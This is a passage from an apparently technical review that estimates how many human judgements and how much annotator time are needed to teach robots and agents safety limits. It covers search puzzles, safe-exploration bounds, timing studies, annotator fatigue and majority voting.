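With 11 trials and five violations, for example, the sum is 11 + 55 + 165 + 330 + 462 = 1,023, which equals the number of settings. When v is as large as n, the sum becomes 2ⁿ − 1. *An analysis of a bounded resource search puzzle* explains that this is why halving is optimal if breakages don't matter.

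The last column of the table shows when each plan has the lowest total loss if both limits are reached. It expresses how bad a violation is as an equivalent number of trials, counting the owner's verdict as part of each trial.

| Violations, at most | Trials, at most | Extra trials compared with the row above | Best plan if a violation costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | | Less than 0.2 trials |
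| 5 | 11 | 1 | 0.2 to 2 trials |
| 4 | 13 | 2 | 2 to 6 trials |
| 3 | 19 | 6 | 6 to 26 trials |
| 2 | 45 | 26 | 26 to 978 trials |
| 1 | 1,023 | 978 | More than 978 trials |

One extra trial is enough to avoid the first five violations, but reducing the number allowed from two to one adds many more trials. With two violations allowed, the robot can try setting 45, then 89, then 132, with each jump one setting shorter than the last. After the first rejection, it goes back to the last accepted setting and moves up one setting at a time. With only one violation allowed, it must move up one setting at a time from the start, which takes about 512 trials on average.

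If a violation counts as much as ten trials, the best plan in the table is the one with three violations and 19 trials, for a total of at most 49. A plan that minimises the worst-case total directly reduces that maximum to 47, because it can allow more violations when it has used fewer trials.

The number of violations also doesn't measure how bad they are. When the owner accepts no movement at all, halving starts with a trial 512 settings too fast. The plan with two violations never exceeds her limit by more than 45 settings, and the plan with one violation never exceeds it by more than one setting. If a faster robot does more damage, the cautious plans are more worthwhile than they appear from the table.

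If the owner could judge settings accurately from descriptions, ten questions in advance would replace all these trials. Even a rough idea of her limit saves many trials. If she can tell only which sixteenth of the dial contains it, four questions leave 63 settings to test. The worst case then falls from 19 trials to 7 if she allows three violations, from 45 to 11 if she allows two, and from 1,023 to 63 if she allows one.

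### Rejecting unsafe options after a limited number of uses

On the speed dial, one verdict settles whether a setting is safe. Other options cause harm only occasionally, so one harmless use is weak evidence that they are safe. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) studies how often an agent must use such options before it can reject them. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) is an extended version. Both papers count every use of an unsafe option, even if that use causes no harm. The 2021 paper calls this count exposure.

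If no risk of harm is acceptable, the agent can drop an option the first time it causes harm. An option that causes harm in 5% of uses lasts 20 uses on average. The agent never drops a safe option, because safe options never cause harm.

If some risk is acceptable, one harmful use is not enough evidence that an option is unsafe. Suppose an option is unsafe if it causes harm in more than 10% of uses. The agent keeps a score for each option that measures how much better a 10% harm rate explains the results than a 5% rate does. Each harmful use adds 0.69 to the score, and each harmless use subtracts 0.05. The agent drops the option when its score reaches log(1/α), where α is the largest share of clearly safe options the agent may drop on average. If α is 10%, the threshold is 2.3, so four harmful uses in a row are enough.

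For a harm limit μ and a gap ε between the two rates, the average number of times the agent uses an unsafe option is at most

1 + log(1/α) / [ μ log(μ/(μ − ε)) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε)) ]

| Clearly safe means harm in at most | Clearly safe options lost, at most | Uses of each unsafe option, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of uses | 10% | 112 |
| 5% of uses | 1% | 224 |
| 8% of uses | 10% | 910 |

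Keeping more of the safe options therefore means using the unsafe ones more often. The test gives no guarantee about options whose rates fall between the two, so the agent may keep or drop them. In a simulation with the settings in the first row and 1,000 options, the average was below the bound, partly because many unsafe options were well over the limit.

The total exposure stays finite however long the agent runs. By contrast, an agent looking for the option with the highest reward has to keep trying inferior ones occasionally, so the number of these trials grows without limit. An option that survives the test may still be unsafe, though, because one that causes harm once in a million uses may survive for years under the zero-tolerance rule.

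The 2021 paper extends the zero-tolerance rule to actions whose harm appears only several steps later. When every available action in a state leads to harm, the agent also rules out the actions that lead to that state. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned which moves would make it hit a wall or an obstacle. It then learned to reach a goal and succeeded in all 100 test runs, while a standard agent succeeded in 49 after 20,000 training episodes. The method also reduced violations on the new task, but the comparison leaves out the two million earlier episodes in which the robot learned what to avoid, many of which could have ended in a collision.

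Castellano and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the harm. If only the owner can recognise it, she must judge every use, so 112 uses of an unsafe option require 112 queries.

### Paying for more accuracy

How quickly human effort grows with accuracy depends mainly on whether each answer is exact. The table compares what ten times more accuracy requires in four problems from earlier in the report. The last two rows use Bennett and colleagues' theoretical upper bounds for SABRE and the leading terms in Chen and colleagues' bounds.

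| Problem | What becomes ten times smaller | Human answers | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dial, judged from descriptions | The gap between settings | Three or four more | None |
| Adaptive Constraint Learning | The distance from the limit to the nearest option | About 100 times as many | About 100 times as many |
| SABRE, from ε = 0.1 to 0.01 | The shortfall in reward | Twice as many | At least ten times as many |
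| Training within limits on noisy human judgements | The shortfall in reward | 100 million times as many | A million times as many |

An exact answer can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so the number of questions grows slowly. Noisy answers have to be averaged, and halving the error of the average takes four times as many answers. Chen and colleagues' bound grows fastest because their method also has to measure safety margins very precisely.

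These bounds rest on different assumptions, so they don't show which method would need fewer answers on the same task. SABRE's advantage comes largely from assuming that the person is never wrong, and without that assumption it would need to repeat questions too.

### From queries to minutes

Most of the theory counts the answers people give but not the time they spend giving them. Bennett and colleagues count calls to a "labeling oracle", which stands in for the person, and Chen and colleagues simulated all their evaluators. Two recent studies measured how long people take to make safety judgements, though neither used the judgements to teach an agent its constraints.

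He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 21 professional annotators who each compared 100 pairs of chatbot responses and chose the less harmful one or called it a tie. Judgements took a mean of 56.2 seconds and a median of 48.0, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds, so the working time was longer. Later, the annotators watched a replay and explained their reasoning aloud, which took another 308.5 seconds per judgement, making an explained judgement about six and a half times as long as an unexplained one. The explanations helped a language model predict each annotator's other judgements more than a record of their mouse movements and clicks did.

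Judgements about driving can be much faster. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, showed people camera images with a planned path and an expert driver's path, and asked whether the plan added any danger. They report an average of 5.3 seconds per scene. For one system's plans, the average was 6.9 seconds and the median 4.9. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' driving experiment, judgements took about eight seconds per pair of clips.

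The next table converts some of the counts in this report into working time at 6.9 and 56.2 seconds per answer.

| Answers | At the driving pace | At the chatbot pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions about the speed dial | 1 minute | 9 minutes |
| 112 verdicts on one unsafe option | 13 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 280 labels in SABRE's simulation | 32 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 1,023 speed trials, one setting at a time | 2 hours | 16 hours |
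| 157 million answers in Chen and colleagues' language-model experiment | 300,000 hours | 2.5 million hours |

These are rough estimates, because people may take more or less time to judge a robot's speed or a camera image. They also exclude the time spent running each trial, training the annotators and waiting between questions. An owner who answers ten questions in a row loses less time than one who is interrupted ten times during the day.

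The answer format also affects how long an answer takes. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), which included comparisons of responses for safety, choosing between two responses took 45.2 seconds and giving a five-point rating took 52.8 seconds. The paper's own format, which also lets people express hesitation, took 38.1 seconds. A different group of only five annotators used each format, so some of the difference may come from the annotators.

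### Tired and hurried answers

Further questions can become less worth asking as a person answers more of them, because later answers may be less reliable. The fuzzy-sets study reports that its measure of quality fell by 0.08 per hour for two-way choices, 0.06 for five-point ratings and 0.03 for the new format.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs that people had stopped thinking about each answer. Three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two of the three annotators, and their long runs became more common in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. The pattern resembles the approval habits of people supervising coding agents, although the study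 had only three annotators and tested sentiment labelling rather than safety judgements.

Safety questions may be especially prone to this problem, since most of the answers could be "yes". According to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), repeating the same label makes people more tired and distracted, so they are more likely to mislabel an item that needs a different answer. Among permission requests, that item is the dangerous one. The paper suggests randomizing the order, but this helps little if nearly all the items have the same answer.

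Asking questions whose answers are hard to predict may help more. When a question splits the remaining speed settings in half, "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. A request that people approve 97% of the time gives the robot only about a fifth as much information on average. Unpredictable questions may also keep the owner alert.

Questions are much less worthwhile when the user is inattentive. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If the user always recognises it, a question is worthwhile when a violation is more than 1,000 times as bad as having to answer the question. If the user refuses only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, a violation would have to be more than about 7,350 times as bad, even if the user never refused a harmless command.

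### When asking again helps

If a person's mistakes are random, the robot can reduce them by asking several people, or the same person on different days. Suppose each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Two or three wrong answers out of three have a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. The robot can also stop asking once the majority is certain, so if the first two of three answers agree, it doesn't need the third. The table applies this to the ten questions about the speed dial.

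| Answers per question | Total answers on average | Chance that a result is wrong | Chance that all ten results are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 35% |
| Majority of 3 | 22 | 2.8% | 75% |
| Majority of 5 | 33 | 0.9% | 92% |

Assuming a constant error rate is pessimistic, since the owner is unlikely to misjudge a speed far from her limit. But the table shows why a long sequence of questions needs more reliable answers than a single question does.

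A majority vote treats a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" alike, but only a wrong "yes" is dangerous for Zhang and colleagues' robot. The robot could instead ask twice and act only if both answers are "yes". With the same 10% error rate, it would wrongly get permission 1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a majority of three, and it would never need a third answer. However, it would be wrongly refused 19% of the time. This rule would not suit SABRE, where a wrong "no" can also be dangerous.

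Asking more people does not correct a misunderstanding that they all share. Suppose the error rate is still 10%, but half of those errors occur because the question misleads everybody in the same way. A majority vote of three people is then wrong 5.8% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 5.1% of the time. Adding more people cannot bring the error below 5%.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked suggestions from an AI system that contained deliberate errors. They corrected 82% of simple spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules of the task. If these rates applied equally to every person and item, a majority vote of three people would raise accuracy to 91% on the spelling errors but lower it to 23% on the others, because most people get those wrong. Participants also sped up, from 71 seconds on each of the first three items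 to 48 seconds on each of the rest. Those who spent more time were generally more accurate, although they also changed more things that were already right.

Sun and colleagues found both careless errors and misunderstandings in their driving study. Some annotators missed a small drift onto the double yellow lines because they hadn't used the magnifier, and a second look could have caught that. Others mistook a two-way road for a one-way road, so the car's position looked harmless, and they would probably give the same answer if asked again.

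The three researchers' scene labels had 79.3% overlap, and the two other annotators were less consistent. Two of the researchers had also been inconsistent at first, but improved after Sun and colleagues added more examples to the instructions. Better instructions take time to write and read, but they can correct an error that people would repeat if asked the same question again. Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since everyone can learn the same mistake from the examples.

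A robot can also direct a person's attention within each question. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, note that people who teach a robot attend to only some aspects of a task. Their robot works out which aspects the earlier teaching left unclear, chooses comparisons that would clarify them, and explains what to look at. In simulation, this way of choosing comparisons did up to 30.8% better than a standard method when there were few questions. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The study concerned rewards, but an owner comparing two routes could also overlook a scratch on the floor. If an explanation takes her ten seconds to read and prevents that mistake, it is a better use of her time than answering the same question three times.
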